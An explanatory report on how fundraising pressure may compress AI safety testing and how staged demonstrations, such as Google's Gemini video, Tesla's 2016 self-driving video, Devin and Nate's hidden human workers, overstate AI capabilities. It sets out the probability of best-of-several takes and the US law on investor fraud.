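# How Fundraising and Staged Demonstrations Affect the Testing of AI Systems

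## How AI companies raise money, show their models and test them

Companies that build advanced AI systems need a great deal of money before those systems earn any, and they raise much of it from investors. To win over investors and customers, they demonstrate their systems on stage and in videos, and publish tables of test scores when they release a new model. They also test their systems for danger before release and, for the most part, decide for themselves when they have tested enough. Critics suspect that, because it needs money, a company trying to close a deal will exaggerate its system's abilities in demonstrations and test the system less than it should. Some reply that companies rush for ordinary commercial reasons, and others that much of the useful testing happens after release anyway.

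Investors put $698.3 billion into private companies worldwide in the first nine months of 2026, twice as much as a year earlier, according to figures from the data firm CB Insights in Kommersant's *Мировой венчур пошел на рекорд* (2026). AI companies took $495.5 billion of that. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, together raised about a third of the worldwide total. International Business Times' *AI is Taking Almost Two Thirds of All Venture Funding* (2026) reports, using data from Crunchbase, that total funding fell by 25% between the second and third quarters, though a record 27 companies raised $1 billion or more each.

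### Selling shares

In a funding round, a private company sells new shares to investors at an agreed valuation, or price for the whole company. Early in 2026, OpenAI and its investors agreed on a "pre-money" valuation of $730 billion, the price before any new money came in. The investors then committed $122 billion, and OpenAI (2026) announced on 31 March that the round had closed at a "post-money" valuation of $852 billion, the sum of the two. Once all the money is in, the new shares make up 122/852 of the company, or about 14%.

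Companies and investors negotiate a valuation, and it can change quickly. In late September 2026, OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion before the new money, according to people familiar with the talks cited in The Straits Times' *OpenAI targets US$30 billion in funding at US$1.4 trillion value* (2026). By 25 October, the target valuation had dropped to $1.25 trillion, according to Dina's *OpenAI funding round valuation cut to $1.25tn as UAE and Coatue lead* (2026). One per cent of that is more than $12 billion, so good or bad news about a model during the talks can matter a great deal.

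Investors can hold back part of their money until a company reaches a stated goal, or milestone. Amazon agreed to invest $50 billion in OpenAI partly on such terms, according to Amazon's *Form 8-K* (2026), a notice to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the stock-market regulator. The first $15 billion was due on 31 March. Amazon could pay the other $35 billion whenever it chose, but it had to pay once OpenAI met "specified milestones" or listed its shares in the US, whichever came first. It would have five business days to pay after being notified that the milestones had been met. The commitment would lapse at the end of 2028.

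The public copy of the contract leaves out what the milestone was. Some reporters guessed that it was artificial general intelligence, a loosely defined point at which AI matches people across a wide range of tasks, but GeekWire took a remark by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as a sign that it was something else. Amazon had paid the full sum by the end of July, while OpenAI was still unlisted, and gave no reason, according to PYMNTS's *Amazon Completes $50 Billion Investment in OpenAI*. If a milestone were a test score, billions of dollars would depend directly on how someone ran the test. Outsiders cannot tell whether this milestone was a test score, or whether Amazon simply used its right to pay early.

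An employee share sale usually brings the company no new money. Staff at a private company often hold shares as part of their pay but have no exchange on which to sell them, so from time to time the company lets them sell some to outside investors at a set price. CB Insights, in *State of Venture Q1’26* (2026), called sales of existing private shares a "market staple" that had once been a niche tool. These sales matter for testing because the engineers who build a model and the people who test it may both have savings that depend on what investors think of the company in a particular month.

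An initial public offering (IPO) is the first sale of a company's shares to the general public. In the US, the company usually starts by confidentially sending the SEC a draft registration statement on Form S-1. SEC staff comment on the draft, and the company revises it. The SEC's *Draft Registration Statement Processing Procedures Expanded* (2017) has let companies of any size do this since July 2017, so long as they make the drafts public at least 15 days before the road show, a series of presentations to large investors. A company that abandons its IPO before publishing its drafts can keep them secret and so avoid looking like "damaged goods", as lawyers writing on JD Supra point out. The public S-1 contains the prospectus, which sets out the company's finances and risks. Sales can go ahead once the SEC declares the registration statement effective.

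An IPO date therefore stays tentative for a long time. When Anthropic (2026) announced its confidential filing on 1 June, it had not set a price or the number of shares, and it made the offering subject to market conditions. Axios, in *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch*, estimated that the company could go public in mid-August if it followed the example of SpaceX, the rocket company that owns the AI developer xAI.

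The law also limits promotion around an offering. Section 5 of the Securities Act bars a company from making written offers of its shares until it has filed a prospectus with a price range, and the SEC reads "offer" broadly. The law firm Gibson Dunn warns in its guide *Communications during the IPO Process Best Practices and Pitfalls* (2025) that even remarks about a company's growth may count. Lawyers call a breach "gun-jumping" and the restricted stretch the "quiet period". The SEC says in its explanation of the *quiet period* that companies may still release factual information about their business. An ordinary model launch can plausibly count as this, so a company preparing for an IPO may have to stop promoting its shares but still be able to release a product that draws favorable attention to them.

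### From finished training to launch

Developers train a model on very large amounts of text, code and other data, then train it further to follow instructions, use tools and refuse certain requests. During training they save versions called checkpoints. Testing often begins on a checkpoint slightly different from the one customers will get, because waiting for the final version would leave the testers idle. A fixed launch date can increase this difference, because when training runs late, testers work on an earlier checkpoint and developers release the last changes with little testing.

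Capability evaluations test what a model can do. Many are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. The score depends a good deal on elicitation, the work of drawing out the model's full ability through prompts, tools and repeated attempts. Two teams can test the same checkpoint on the same tasks and get different scores because one put more effort into elicitation.

Safety evaluations test whether a system can cause or help cause serious harm, and whether its safeguards hold. They overlap with capability evaluations. For example, a model's skill at finding software flaws is a selling point to security firms, but it could also help a criminal break into a hospital's network. The two kinds of evaluation differ in the work that follows the score. A safety tester has to compare the score with the danger thresholds in the company's safety framework, which is its published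 policy on which risks it tests for and what it will do when a model reaches a threshold. The tester then tries to get around the safeguards and, if that succeeds, waits for a repair and tries again.

A shortage of time affects some of these tests more than others. Weak elicitation produces a low score. A company has good reason to assign staff to fix a low score on a benchmark meant for launch day, but people in a hurry have little reason to doubt a low score on a test for dangerous abilities, where it is welcome. Attempts to break safeguards are also easy to cut short because they have no natural end, and more days of work might or might not reveal another way in.

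External testers (people or organisations outside the developer) tend to start late because they need a nearly final model. They also need accounts, a contract, and sometimes a version with the safeguards off. Suppose a developer allows eight weeks between the end of training and the launch, with the last four for external testers. If training overruns by three weeks and the launch date doesn't change, five weeks remain for everything, and the external testers may get only one, even if nobody decided that their work was unimportant.

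The next step is the safety sign-off, in which a named person or body decides whether the system is safe enough to release. They can in principle refuse, but refusing is harder once the company has sent out invitations, briefed customers or promised investors a product by a certain month. Meanwhile, staff write the system card, a report on the model's abilities, tests, risks and safeguards that developers usually publish at launch. Results that arrive after the text is final may be left out or added in a later update. The company is least likely to reschedule the announcement, which includes the demonstration, benchmark table and prices.

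In real launches, these steps overlap, and companies repeat some of them for each new checkpoint. Many developers also practise iterative deployment, releasing systems in stages and repairing safeguards as problems appear in use. Under this approach, a short test before launch may be reasonable if the first release is small and easy to reverse. The number of days spent testing is also an imperfect measure of thoroughness, since a well-prepared team with automated tests can do in three days what once took three weeks. But such a team can do little to shorten a test that needs human experts or a fix that takes a month.

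### What investors can see

Unlike a company listed on a US exchange, a private company does not have to publish audited accounts. The investors who lead a funding round can usually negotiate access to its accounts, and perhaps to its unreleased models, if they agree to keep what they learn secret. Everyone else, including most smaller investors, depends on what the company chooses to announce.

In its March announcement, a typical example, OpenAI reported revenue of $2 billion a month and more than 900 million weekly ChatGPT users, and promoted GPT-5.4 as "our most capable model yet". The announcement contains nothing on how the company tested that model for danger. OpenAI publishes such material in system cards, but it chose to present revenue, users and capability alongside its share price. Anthropic (2026), announcing a $65 billion round on 28 May at a post-money valuation of $965 billion,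 gave a "run-rate revenue" above $47 billion, which is a projection of annual revenue from a recent period's sales. Twelve days later, in *Anthropic*, an analyst's note for the data firm PitchBook, Rolfes (2026) was still listing what the prospectus would have to show to justify that valuation. Investors had agreed the price before the public had audited figures to judge it by.

Much of what an investor in an AI company pays for is models that do not exist yet, and even audited accounts describe only the past. The investor wants to know whether the next model will be better than those of competitors, but an outsider cannot inspect the training run and might not know what to look for. Instead, the investor can watch a demonstration or compare the company's benchmark scores with a rival's, though the company generally picks the tasks in both cases.

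This matters most for products that nobody outside the company can use yet, such as a prototype robot or next year's model. It matters less once a model is on sale, because anyone can pay a few dollars to try it. Even after release, though, outsiders can't easily see how much effort went into safety testing. A customer can find out in an afternoon whether a model writes good code, but not whether its developer spent two weeks or two days checking that it would not help somebody make a weapon. An extra week of work on the demonstration is therefore likely to bring a visible benefit, while an extra week of safety testing mostly is not. Companies still have some incentive to test for safety, since a serious accident could badly damage a valuation and large business customers care about security. The strength of that incentive probably depends on how likely the company thinks an accident is before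 the deal closes.

### Four kinds of deadline

The need to raise money may change what a company tests, how long it tests, and what it discloses, and it may change one of these without the others. For example, a company might run every planned test at full length but publish only the flattering results, or it might give a complete and honest account of a test that lasted two days.

A rush before a launch does not show that money caused it. At least four kinds of date can produce the same late nights.

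| Deadline | Who sets the date | What a delay costs | Where evidence of it might turn up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financing deadline | The company and its investors; in an IPO, the SEC's review also affects it | A lower price, a late payment or no deal | Contracts, regulatory filings, closing dates |
| Rival's launch | A competitor, often without warning | Customers and attention | A launch that moves soon after a competitor's news |
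| Conference date | An event organiser, or the company itself, months ahead | An empty slot on stage | A public date that predates the testing |
| Internal product plan | The company's own managers | Broken promises to customers, delay to the next model | Planning documents, mostly visible through leaks or lawsuits |

Fundraising and model launches can overlap. Chowdhry (2026), in *Anthropic*, reported that Anthropic launched a new model, Claude Opus 4.8, on the day it announced its $65 billion round. It submitted its draft S-1 four days later. These dates are equally consistent with a launch timed to please investors, a financing announcement held until the model was ready, or two separate plans that happened to finish in the same week.

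The effects of rivalry are even harder to separate from those of finance. The Straits Times noted that OpenAI's $1.4 trillion target would have lifted it back above Anthropic's most recent private valuation. A competitor's better model can also hurt a company by lowering its share price as well as by taking its customers. A launch that was rescheduled when the financing was, or a payment that depended on a release by a certain day, would be better evidence of financial pressure than dates that merely coincide. Hurried testing at a company that didn't need outside money would be evidence for rivalry instead, because a funding round couldn't explain it.

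## How a staged demonstration overstates what a system can do

In a staged demonstration, a company arranges the tasks, takes, editing or human help so that its system looks more capable than it is in ordinary use. Even real footage of its system doing a job well can mislead people if the company leaves out the nine times the system failed.

### Choosing the tasks

The simplest way to stage a demonstration is to try a system on many tasks and show only the ones it does well. Viewers tend to assume that those tasks are typical and that the system would do about as well on their own tasks.

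People make this mistake more easily when a robot looks human. In Ars Technica's *The skeptic's guide to humanoid robots going viral on the Internet*, Jonathan Hurst, a co-founder of the robot maker Agility Robotics, says that people who see such a robot dance assume it can do whatever else a dancer can. He says many start-ups "prey on that" to raise money. Sergey Levine, a computer scientist who co-founded the robotics company Physical Intelligence, adds that pouring wine from any bottle into any glass in any setting is a lot harder than doing a backflip on stage. His co-founder Karol Hausman told Understanding AI that people, himself included, are bad at judging which feats are impressive, since something as simple as picking up a can of Coke turns out to be very difficult. All three have their own robots to promote and may want people to discount competitors' acrobatics. Still, a buyer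 can easily test their point by asking the robot to do a task the company did not choose.

Where a demonstration takes place matters as well as the task. Dipam Patel, a robotics researcher at Purdue University, suggests in the same guide that viewers ask whether a robot is somewhere new or repeating a task in the place where it learned it.

### Recording many takes

A company can also run its system on one task many times and publish only the best attempt. The viewer sees one success and takes it for the usual result.

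Suppose a system succeeds with probability p on each take, independently of the others. All k takes fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one clean take is 1 − (1 − p)^k. For a system that works 30% of the time, the chance of at least one clean take in ten is 1 − 0.7^10, or about 97%. On average, the crew will need only three or four takes to get one.

| Success rate of the system | Clean take in 1 | Clean take in 3 | Clean take in 10 | Clean take in 30 |
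|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 27% | 65% | 96% |
| 30% | 30% | 66% | 97% | over 99.9% |
| 50% | 50% | 88% | 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 90% | 90% | 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Suppose an investor thinks a system is equally likely to be a good one that works 90% of the time or a poor one that works 30% of the time. If the investor watches a single unedited attempt and it succeeds, the evidence favours the good system by 3 to 1, and the investor should now be 75% confident that the system is good. If the company instead shows the best of ten takes, the good system would almost certainly have produced at least one success, but the poor system would have done so 97% of the time. That favours the good system by only about 1.03 to 1, so the investor's confidence should rise from 50% to about 51%. An investor who doesn't know about the other nine takes will still become 75% confident.

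Real takes affect one another. A crew that changes the prompt, the lighting or the route after each failure will get a higher success rate than a customer would. But a genuine success does at least show that the system doesn't fail at the same point every time.

A short clip can also mislead because errors add up over a long task. If any single mistake spoils the result, a system that gets each step right 90% of the time will finish a ten-step task only about 35% of the time (0.9^10). To finish 90% of the time, it would have to get each step right about 99% of the time. A system that notices and repairs its own mistakes will do better, but a one-step clip doesn't show whether the system can do this. Even a film of the whole task might not help much, because a crew that filmed ten attempts, each with a 35% chance of success, would get at least one clean run about 99% of the time.

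### Edits, hidden operators and unfinished products

Viewers may infer that a system is fast if a company cuts the waiting out of a video, and that it needs no supervision if the company cuts out its mistakes. Some companies speed up the video instead. Patel notes that robots are usually very slow, partly for safety, and that companies sometimes disclose that a video runs at two or four times normal speed. Editing can also remove moments when someone helped the system, such as by rewording a question.

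Hiding a human operator misleads viewers more seriously, because they credit the machine with the operator's eyesight and judgment. A robot under remote control shows that its joints and motors can manage the movements, but not that its software could decide which movements to make.

The last technique is to show a planned product as if it existed. Viewers infer that it works now and that they will be able to buy it soon. The company doesn't need even one successful take, because a film crew can make a good video of a system that never works. Some cases of hidden operators or fake products, including those of the shopping app Nate and the truck maker Nikola, have led to charges of investor fraud.

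### Google's Gemini video

On 6 December 2023, Google published a video called "Hands-on with Gemini" to promote Gemini, its new AI model. In it, a person talks to Gemini while drawing, holding up objects and playing a game with cups, and Gemini seems to watch and join in. As the person draws a duck, Gemini appears to recognise first a squiggle and then the bird, and it offers facts about ducks. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, shared the video and wrote that the best way to understand Gemini's abilities was "to see them in action".

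The spoken conversation in Google's Gemini demo video never took place. *Google admits the Gemini AI demo hands-on video was staged* (Tom's Hardware, 2023) reports that a Google spokesperson told Bloomberg the company had made the video "using still image frames from the footage, and prompting via text". Staff typed their questions, gave Gemini selected pictures, and dubbed in the spoken lines later.

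Google had explained some of this on launch day in *How it's Made* (Chen, 2023), a blog post for developers by one of its creative directors. When Chen showed Gemini a picture of a fist on its own, it described a person knocking on a wooden door. It recognised rock, paper, scissors after Chen put three pictures of hands together and added, "Hint: it's a game." For the cup game, Chen typed numbered positions for the cups and a format for recording where the ball was, then worked through two swaps as examples. Gemini then got a third swap right and correctly retold the whole game. Chen acknowledged that Gemini would not always succeed, and that swapping two empty cups sometimes seemed to cause errors.

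People who saw only the video could reasonably conclude that Gemini followed live speech and video, and that it could work out a game without coaching. In the YouTube caption, Google disclosed only that it had reduced the delay before Gemini's answers and shortened the answers themselves. The caption left out the still frames, typed prompts, hints and worked examples. Chen's post covers all of these, but it does not give the number of attempts or say which version of Gemini was used. The version mattered because Google was launching more than one. The strongest, Gemini Ultra, was not due until the following year, and people who tried Google's chatbot, Bard, that week got the weaker Gemini Pro, according to Robison (2023), in *Google VP Sissie Hsiao*.

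Oriol Vinyals, a research leader at Google DeepMind, defended the video by writing that it illustrated what products built with Gemini "could look like" and that Google had made it "to inspire developers". Sissie Hsiao, the vice president in charge of Bard, told a conference that it was "completely real" because all the prompts and responses were real. Her defence is hard to reconcile with his, because he presented the video as an illustration of future products and she presented it as a record of what the model had done. Her claim is also true only of the typed prompts, which viewers did not see.

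One reader of Tom's Hardware made a better case for Google, though it is only partly right. The reader commented that Gemini had still done the reasoning and that Google had removed only the steps that turn speech into text and video into pictures. Chen's examples are impressive for 2023, but a person who picks the frames has already decided which moments matter, and a person who supplies a hint has done some of the reasoning.

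The National Advertising Division, an industry body that monitors US advertising, later opened an inquiry as part of its routine checks. It asked whether the video accurately showed how Gemini responded to voice and video prompts, and how quickly. Google agreed to unlist the video, so it would no longer appear in search results, and not to post it on other channels, according to BBB National Programs' *Following National Advertising Division Inquiry, Google Voluntarily Unlists Video* (2024). People could still watch it alongside the blog post explaining how Google made it. The division closed the matter in September 2024, nine months after the launch, without ruling on whether the video was misleading. It said it would treat the claims as if it had recommended that Google drop them.

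Rivalry explains this video better than fundraising does. Google had no funding round approaching, and its parent company, Alphabet, is publicly traded and very profitable, so it did not need one to pay for Gemini. Robison describes a fierce contest with OpenAI in which Google had fallen behind.

### Tesla's self-driving video

Tesla released its video in October 2016. It opens with a statement that the person in the driver's seat is there only for legal reasons and that "The car is driving itself." The car then travels from a house to Tesla's offices and parks. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, wrote on Twitter that the car had done this with "no human input at all".

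The best evidence about how Tesla made the video comes from Ashok Elluswamy, an engineer who worked on it and later ran the company's Autopilot software team. He gave sworn testimony in 2022, in a lawsuit over a fatal crash, and Claims Journal (2023) carried a Reuters report on the transcript. Elluswamy said that the team had made a three-dimensional map of the route in advance, that drivers had taken control during test runs, and that a car had hit a fence while trying to park itself. ZEUS News' *Tesla faked self-driving demo, Autopilot engineer testifies* reports that the team needed several takes to get a run without human intervention. Asked whether the video showed what the Autopilot in Tesla's production cars could do at the time, Elluswamy answered, "It does not." He said its purpose was "to portray what was possible to build into the system".

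Viewers could therefore wrongly conclude that the car could manage an unfamiliar route, that it usually completed trips without help, and that customers could buy a car that did the same. Tesla was by then selling "full self-driving" as an option, initially for as little as $3,000 (Hetzner, 2023, *Top Tesla engineer confesses he staged an inaccurate self-driving video*).

Courts have not settled whether the video was deceptive. In a case about another fatal crash, Florida trial judge Reid Scott wrote that the video contained no indication that it was "aspirational", according to InsideEVs' *Judge Finds Reasonable Evidence That Tesla, Musk Knew Autopilot Was Defective*. Scott allowed the dead driver's family to seek punitive damages, partly because of how Tesla had advertised the technology. An appeal court reversed that decision in *Tesla, Inc., A/K/A Tesla Florida, Inc. v. Kim Banner* (Kuntz,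 2025). In Florida, a plaintiff seeking punitive damages must show negligence serious enough for a manslaughter conviction, and the court found that the family had not. Kuntz pointed to Tesla's repeated warnings to drivers and did not discuss the video, so the ruling neither confirms nor rejects Scott's reading of it.

When Tesla promoted the video in October 2016, it had a reason to want a high share price, though by Musk's account it was not about to raise cash. In August it had told investors that it planned to raise money by the end of the year, as Electrek's *Tesla (TSLA) and SolarCity (SCTY) ‘will not need to raise equity’* noted. But on 9 October, 11 days before Tesla promoted the video, Musk said that the company would not need to raise any that quarter and "probably not" in the next, according to Fortune's *Elon Musk Says Tesla Won’t Have To Raise Funds In Fourth Quarter* (2016).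 The share price mattered because Tesla was asking shareholders to approve its purchase of the solar company SolarCity. It planned to pay with about 11 million new shares, according to Fortune (2016), so the value of the offer rose and fell with Tesla's share price. In a filing for that deal on 26 October, Tesla (2016) listed self-driving hardware in every new car among its highlights.

### Cognition's Devin

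In March 2024, a months-old start-up called Cognition used a blog post and video demonstrations to introduce Devin, an AI agent that writes and repairs software. In *Introducing Devin, the first AI software engineer*, Cognition's chief executive, Wu (2024), called Devin a "tireless, skilled teammate" that could carry out engineering tasks involving thousands of decisions. That is a strong claim about reliability, because a system that never corrected itself could make only about one mistake in every 9,500 decisions if it were to finish a 1,000-decision job nine times in ten. Wu did say that Devin could fix its mistakes, so its reliability depended heavily on how well it did that.

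Devin went on general sale in December 2024, and outsiders soon published their own trials. In *Testing Devin* (2024), tuliren, a developer at the company Liquid AI, gave Devin ten varied tasks at a cost of $212. It fully succeeded at one, the simplest, and partly succeeded at another. In *Thoughts On A Month With Devin* (2025), staff at the research company Answer.AI reported 14 failures, three successes and three inconclusive results from 20 tasks. They could find no pattern that predicted which tasks would work.

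Two of Answer.AI's three successes were the first two tasks its staff tried. If they had stopped there and published a video, the video would have shown a perfect record. If every task had the same 15% chance of success, a company that tried ten would have about an 80% chance of getting at least one success to show.

Both trials were small, and neither tested the tasks in Cognition's own videos. Three successes in 20 are statistically compatible with a true success rate of about 5% to 36%. The trials are also weak evidence about later versions. In *Thoughts on Devin After Four Months*, the Liquid AI developer tuliren (2025) wrote in April 2025 that Devin was a good investment at $500 a month and compared it to having several interns, although it still failed when tasks became slightly more complex. The trials do show that a buyer who expected the teammate in Wu's post would have been disappointed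 nine months after the launch.

Cognition raised $21 million early in 2024 at a valuation of $350 million. By the end of March, the month of the launch, it was seeking a valuation of $2 billion with no real revenue, according to Fortune (2024). Clark reported in *Six-Month-Old AI Coding Startup Valued at $2 Billion by Founders Fund* that the venture firm then led a $175 million investment at the $2 billion valuation, a month after leading the earlier round, and added that Cognition had appeared to "flub" its launch.

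The demonstration may not account for the whole increase in Cognition's valuation. Cognition had also turned down offers at $1 billion along the way, and large investors may have tried Devin for themselves. According to Sacra, Cognition raised money at a $48 billion valuation in September 2026, so investors may profit from a company even if its early demonstrations overstated what its product could do.

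### Apple's Siri

Apple demonstrated a more capable version of its voice assistant, Siri, at its developer conference in June 2024. It advertised the new features when it launched the iPhone 16 that September, then delayed them in March 2025 and withdrew the advertisements, according to MacRumors' *Apple to Pay $250 Million to Settle Class Action* (2026). The upgraded Siri was still unavailable in May 2026, IBTimes UK reported.

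Peter Landsheft, an iPhone buyer, sued Apple in March 2025, and seven related cases followed, according to Law360's *Apple Reaches $250M Deal Over Claims It Overhyped IPhone AI*. The plaintiffs alleged that Apple had promoted abilities that did not exist at the time (The Washington Times, 2026). In the *Class Action Settlement Agreement and Release* (2026), signed on 5 May 2026, Apple agreed to pay $250 million. The deal covers about 36 million devices bought in the US between the day of the demonstration and late March 2025, and owners could receive $25 to $95 per device, according to The Next Web.

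Apple admitted no wrongdoing, and the plaintiffs never had to prove their claims in court, as Loeb & Loeb's *When AI Marketing Gets Ahead of AI Engineering* (2026) notes. So no court has decided whether Apple showed working software in June 2024 or something closer to a video of planned features. The delay is undisputed, and it meant that people who bought a phone for these features paid for something they did not get. South Korea's National Pension Service has brought a separate case, alleging that misleading claims about Apple's AI cost shareholders money.

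Apple was already one of the world's most valuable listed companies and was not raising money, but it had phones to sell and a conference date to meet.

### A household robot under remote control

In October 2025, the robotics company 1X began taking orders for NEO, a $20,000 humanoid robot for housework. Joanna Stern of The Wall Street Journal watched it almost fall over while closing a dishwasher and take two minutes to fold a shirt. A person wearing a virtual-reality headset was controlling it, Stern wrote in a passage quoted in Daring Fireball's *Joanna Stern on the 1X Neo, a Humanoid ‘Robot’ Housekeeper* (2025). NEO did none of the tasks in that test on its own, according to Fortune (2025).

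1X's chief executive, Bernt Børnich, was candid with Stern about the human help, DroneXL (2025) noted, so Stern's readers could judge the robot accordingly. Many other people saw only the company's launch video. 1X's post of it on X had drawn 69 million impressions by late October 2026, and 1X did not say in the text of the post whether the robot was acting by itself, according to Token Runner's *Who's Holding the Controller?* (2026). Token Runner also looked at one video from each of ten launches or showcases by robot makers, and recorded only what the makers chose to state. They described the robot as autonomous in three cases, all from the company Figure, and in five they did not say.

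1X has since announced software that it says lets NEO turn a spoken or typed request into "fully autonomous" action, even with unfamiliar objects. The 2025 demonstration was obviously meant to sell advance orders, but there is too little evidence to link it to a particular funding round.

### Illustration and measurement

Companies often reply that a demonstration is meant to illustrate an idea and should not be read as a test. Vinyals and Elluswamy both made this argument, and Tesla's lawyers wrote in a 2022 court filing that "Mere failure to realize a long-term, aspirational goal is not fraud."

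A staged demonstration can still be useful. A film can show developers what they might build faster than a table of results can, and a single genuine success is good evidence that something is possible. For a safety tester, that can be enough. If a model breaks into a computer network in 30% of attempts, a criminal who can try ten times has a 97% chance of getting in, provided each attempt is independent and a failure does not alert the defenders. The same formula gives the chance of filming at least one success in ten attempts, so a best-of-ten video is nearly worthless to a buyer, who needs to know how often the system fails.

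The defence is weakest where the company used the demonstration to make a claim about the present. Musk wrote that Tesla "drives itself", and Pichai offered the Gemini video as the best way to understand the model's abilities; neither presented the demonstration as a picture of the future. Elluswamy gave his explanation under oath six years later, long after customers had paid for the option. An honest illustration needs a label when it is released, where viewers will see it. Google's blog post appeared at the time, but not where the video's viewers would see it.

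### What a demonstration would have to state

For a demonstration to count as evidence of how well a system works, the company would have to disclose how it chose the tasks, including how many it tried and left out. It would also have to report the number of attempts at each task, any video cuts or speed changes, and all human help, from hints in the prompt to remote control. It would have to name the version of the system and say whether customers can use that version yet.

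All this can fit in a short caption. A company might write: "We gave version 2.1, on sale since May, 20 tasks that customers had sent us. It completed nine. We show one of those nine, on the second attempt, with four minutes of waiting removed. Nobody gave the system hints or controlled it." Few marketing departments would want to publish that, but it could help a buyer judge what the system can do.

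A company with a good system would gain a lot by reporting every attempt. Suppose it reports that nine out of ten attempts at a task succeeded. That result favours a success rate of 90% over one of 30% by about 2,800 to 1. If the company showed only the best of the ten attempts, a success would favour the higher rate by just 1.03 to 1. Viewers would still have to trust the company's count unless someone outside it chose the tasks and watched every attempt.

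## When a false demonstration becomes investor fraud

A company can mislead people with a demonstration without breaking the law. In the US, such a demonstration can be investor fraud if it helps to sell shares or support their price, if it hides something an investor would care about, and if the people responsible knew this or recklessly ignored it.

### What the government has to prove

The SEC and federal prosecutors rely mainly on two anti-fraud provisions. Section 17(a) of the Securities Act covers the sale of securities. Section 10(b) of the Securities Exchange Act, together with the SEC's Rule 10b-5, covers purchases and sales. The two provisions apply to private as well as listed companies, as Nisli explains in a 2026 post for the Berkeley Technology Law Journal.

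The government has to identify a false or misleading statement, or a deceptive scheme. It must also show that the falsehood was material, meaning there was a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would have considered it important. Under Rule 10b-5 it must prove that the person acted knowingly or recklessly, while under parts of Section 17(a) negligence is enough. In a criminal case, the jury must find beyond reasonable doubt that the defendant acted wilfully. The SEC does not have to show that anyone believed the lie or lost money, but investors who sue on their own behalf generally do.

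Prosecutors often add a charge of wire fraud, which does not have to involve shares. It covers any scheme to obtain money or property through material lies, if the person meant to defraud and used an email, phone call or other electronic message that crossed a state or national border.

A literally true statement can mislead if it omits a fact that listeners need in order to understand it. But in *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that pure silence does not violate the part of Rule 10b-5 that covers false statements. So a private AI company that publishes nothing about its safety tests probably does not commit fraud by that alone, though one that tells investors its testing was exhaustive after a two-day test might. Stricter duties apply to a prospectus.

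Courts usually treat vague optimism, such as a founder's claim that a shopping app will change how the world buys clothes, as "puffery", or sales talk that no reasonable investor would rely on. A founder who forecasts that AI will handle 90% of orders next year is mostly safe too, if the founder believes it and has some basis for it. But a founder who says that AI handles 90% of orders today has stated a fact that somebody can check. If the true figure is zero, believing that next year's version will work is no defence. Law360's *Founder Of Crypto Startup Block Bits Convicted Of Fraud* reports that a California jury found that a cryptocurrency founder had deceived investors by claiming that automatic trading software was already running. A promise can also be fraudulent if the person making it doesn't intend to keep it, and a former employee's lawsuit against the robot maker Figure AI raises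 a similar question about a safety plan that investors saw.

The line is harder to draw when a company exaggerates something real, as Nisli notes. Suppose an app completes 60% of orders, but its founder reports 90% after leaving out every failure that the engineers blamed on a slow website. A court would have to decide whether a reasonable investor would have wanted to know about the omitted failures. Past cases offer little guidance, partly because so many companies settle. Quinn Emanuel's *The First Real Test* (2026), a law firm's survey of AI fraud cases, describes several settlements in which the accused neither admitted nor denied the SEC's findings. Two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid $225,000 and $175,000 on those terms in 2024 over claims about AI that the SEC found to be false.

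A charge is only an accusation, and a settlement without an admission leaves the facts formally open. A guilty plea or a jury's verdict establishes guilt. The best-known cases have reached very different stages:

| Company | What it faked, by the account of the government or, for Builder.ai, the press | Stage reached |
|---|---|---|
| Nate | Capability | Criminal and civil charges; the founder pleaded not guilty |
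| Nikola | Capability, and the firmness of its orders | The company settled; a jury convicted the founder, whom the president later pardoned |
| Kubient | Results of a product test, and its accounts | The former chief executive pleaded guilty |
| Joonko | Customers and revenue | Criminal and civil charges |
| iLearningEngines | Finances | Criminal charges |
| Builder.ai | Revenue | Press reports and insolvency |

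### Nate's hidden workers

Albert Saniger founded Nate in 2018 so that online shoppers wouldn't have to fill in checkout forms. A shopper who liked a pair of shoes on a retailer's website would tap "buy" in Nate's app, and AI would supposedly pick the size, enter the address and card details, and place the order. Saniger denies the charges, so the account below of what he knew and did is the government's allegation.

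He began pitching investors in the spring of 2019, according to the SEC's *Complaint* (2025). The pitch document described an assistant "able to transact online without human intervention", and he told one venture fund that an average order took 10 seconds. In fact, contract workers, mostly in the Philippines, were typing in the orders. Nate had bought some AI technology and hired data scientists to develop it, but the software could never complete purchases consistently, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York (*Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*).

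Another fund did try to check. Saniger arranged for one of the fund's employees to buy something through the app, and the purchase appeared to work. The employee then asked about the "failure rate today in terms of when a human needs to get involved". On 28 February 2020, Saniger replied that automation succeeded 93% to 97% of the time, and more than 99% of the time on the sites that mattered most to Nate's customers. Five weeks later, the fund invested $4 million, the same amount the other fund had invested a few days earlier.

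Nate opened the app to the public in July 2020 and raised about $34 million more in a round that closed in June 2021, for a total of roughly $42 million. That month, an employee confirmed in a message to Saniger that the automation rate was "essentially zero", and Saniger sold $3 million of his own shares to one of the new investors. A few months later, as the holiday shopping season approached, he had engineers build "bots", simpler programs that work only on websites they have been set up for. He had earlier told investors that Nate did not use them.

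Investors could have learned the truth from Nate's own measurements. A company dashboard displayed the automation rate, but prosecutors say that Saniger restricted access to it, told staff to keep the rate secret and sometimes called it a "trade secret". If the allegations are true, Nate had tested its product adequately, and the deception was in what investors were told about the results.

The demonstrations were harder to recognize as fake than an edited video, because investors could place orders themselves. An investor who chose the shop and the product would reasonably have thought the company could not stage the result. The SEC alleges that Saniger kept engineers on standby to complete test purchases by hand, and that he gave them the email addresses of potential investors on a "VIP" list so that workers could quickly complete any orders those people placed later.

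A better test would have been to place a few orders from an email address that Nate did not recognise and note when each shop received them. In June 2022, Malique Morris reported in The Information that Nate sometimes placed orders hours after customers tapped the button. One slow order could have had an innocent explanation, but if 93% of orders really needed no human help, three random orders would all need it only about once in 2,900 tries (0.07^3). Any investor in the 2021 round could have run this test for a few dollars plus the price of the goods. Investors could also have asked to see the dashboard or to watch an engineer process an order.

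It is unclear why nobody did, or whether someone did and Saniger explained the result away. The fund that asked about failures seems to have treated a purchase Saniger arranged and a percentage he supplied as two independent checks. Regulators were unlikely to step in because, as Nisli points out, the SEC does not routinely review the pitch materials private companies use to raise money. Most of Nate's staff also did not know how little the AI was doing.

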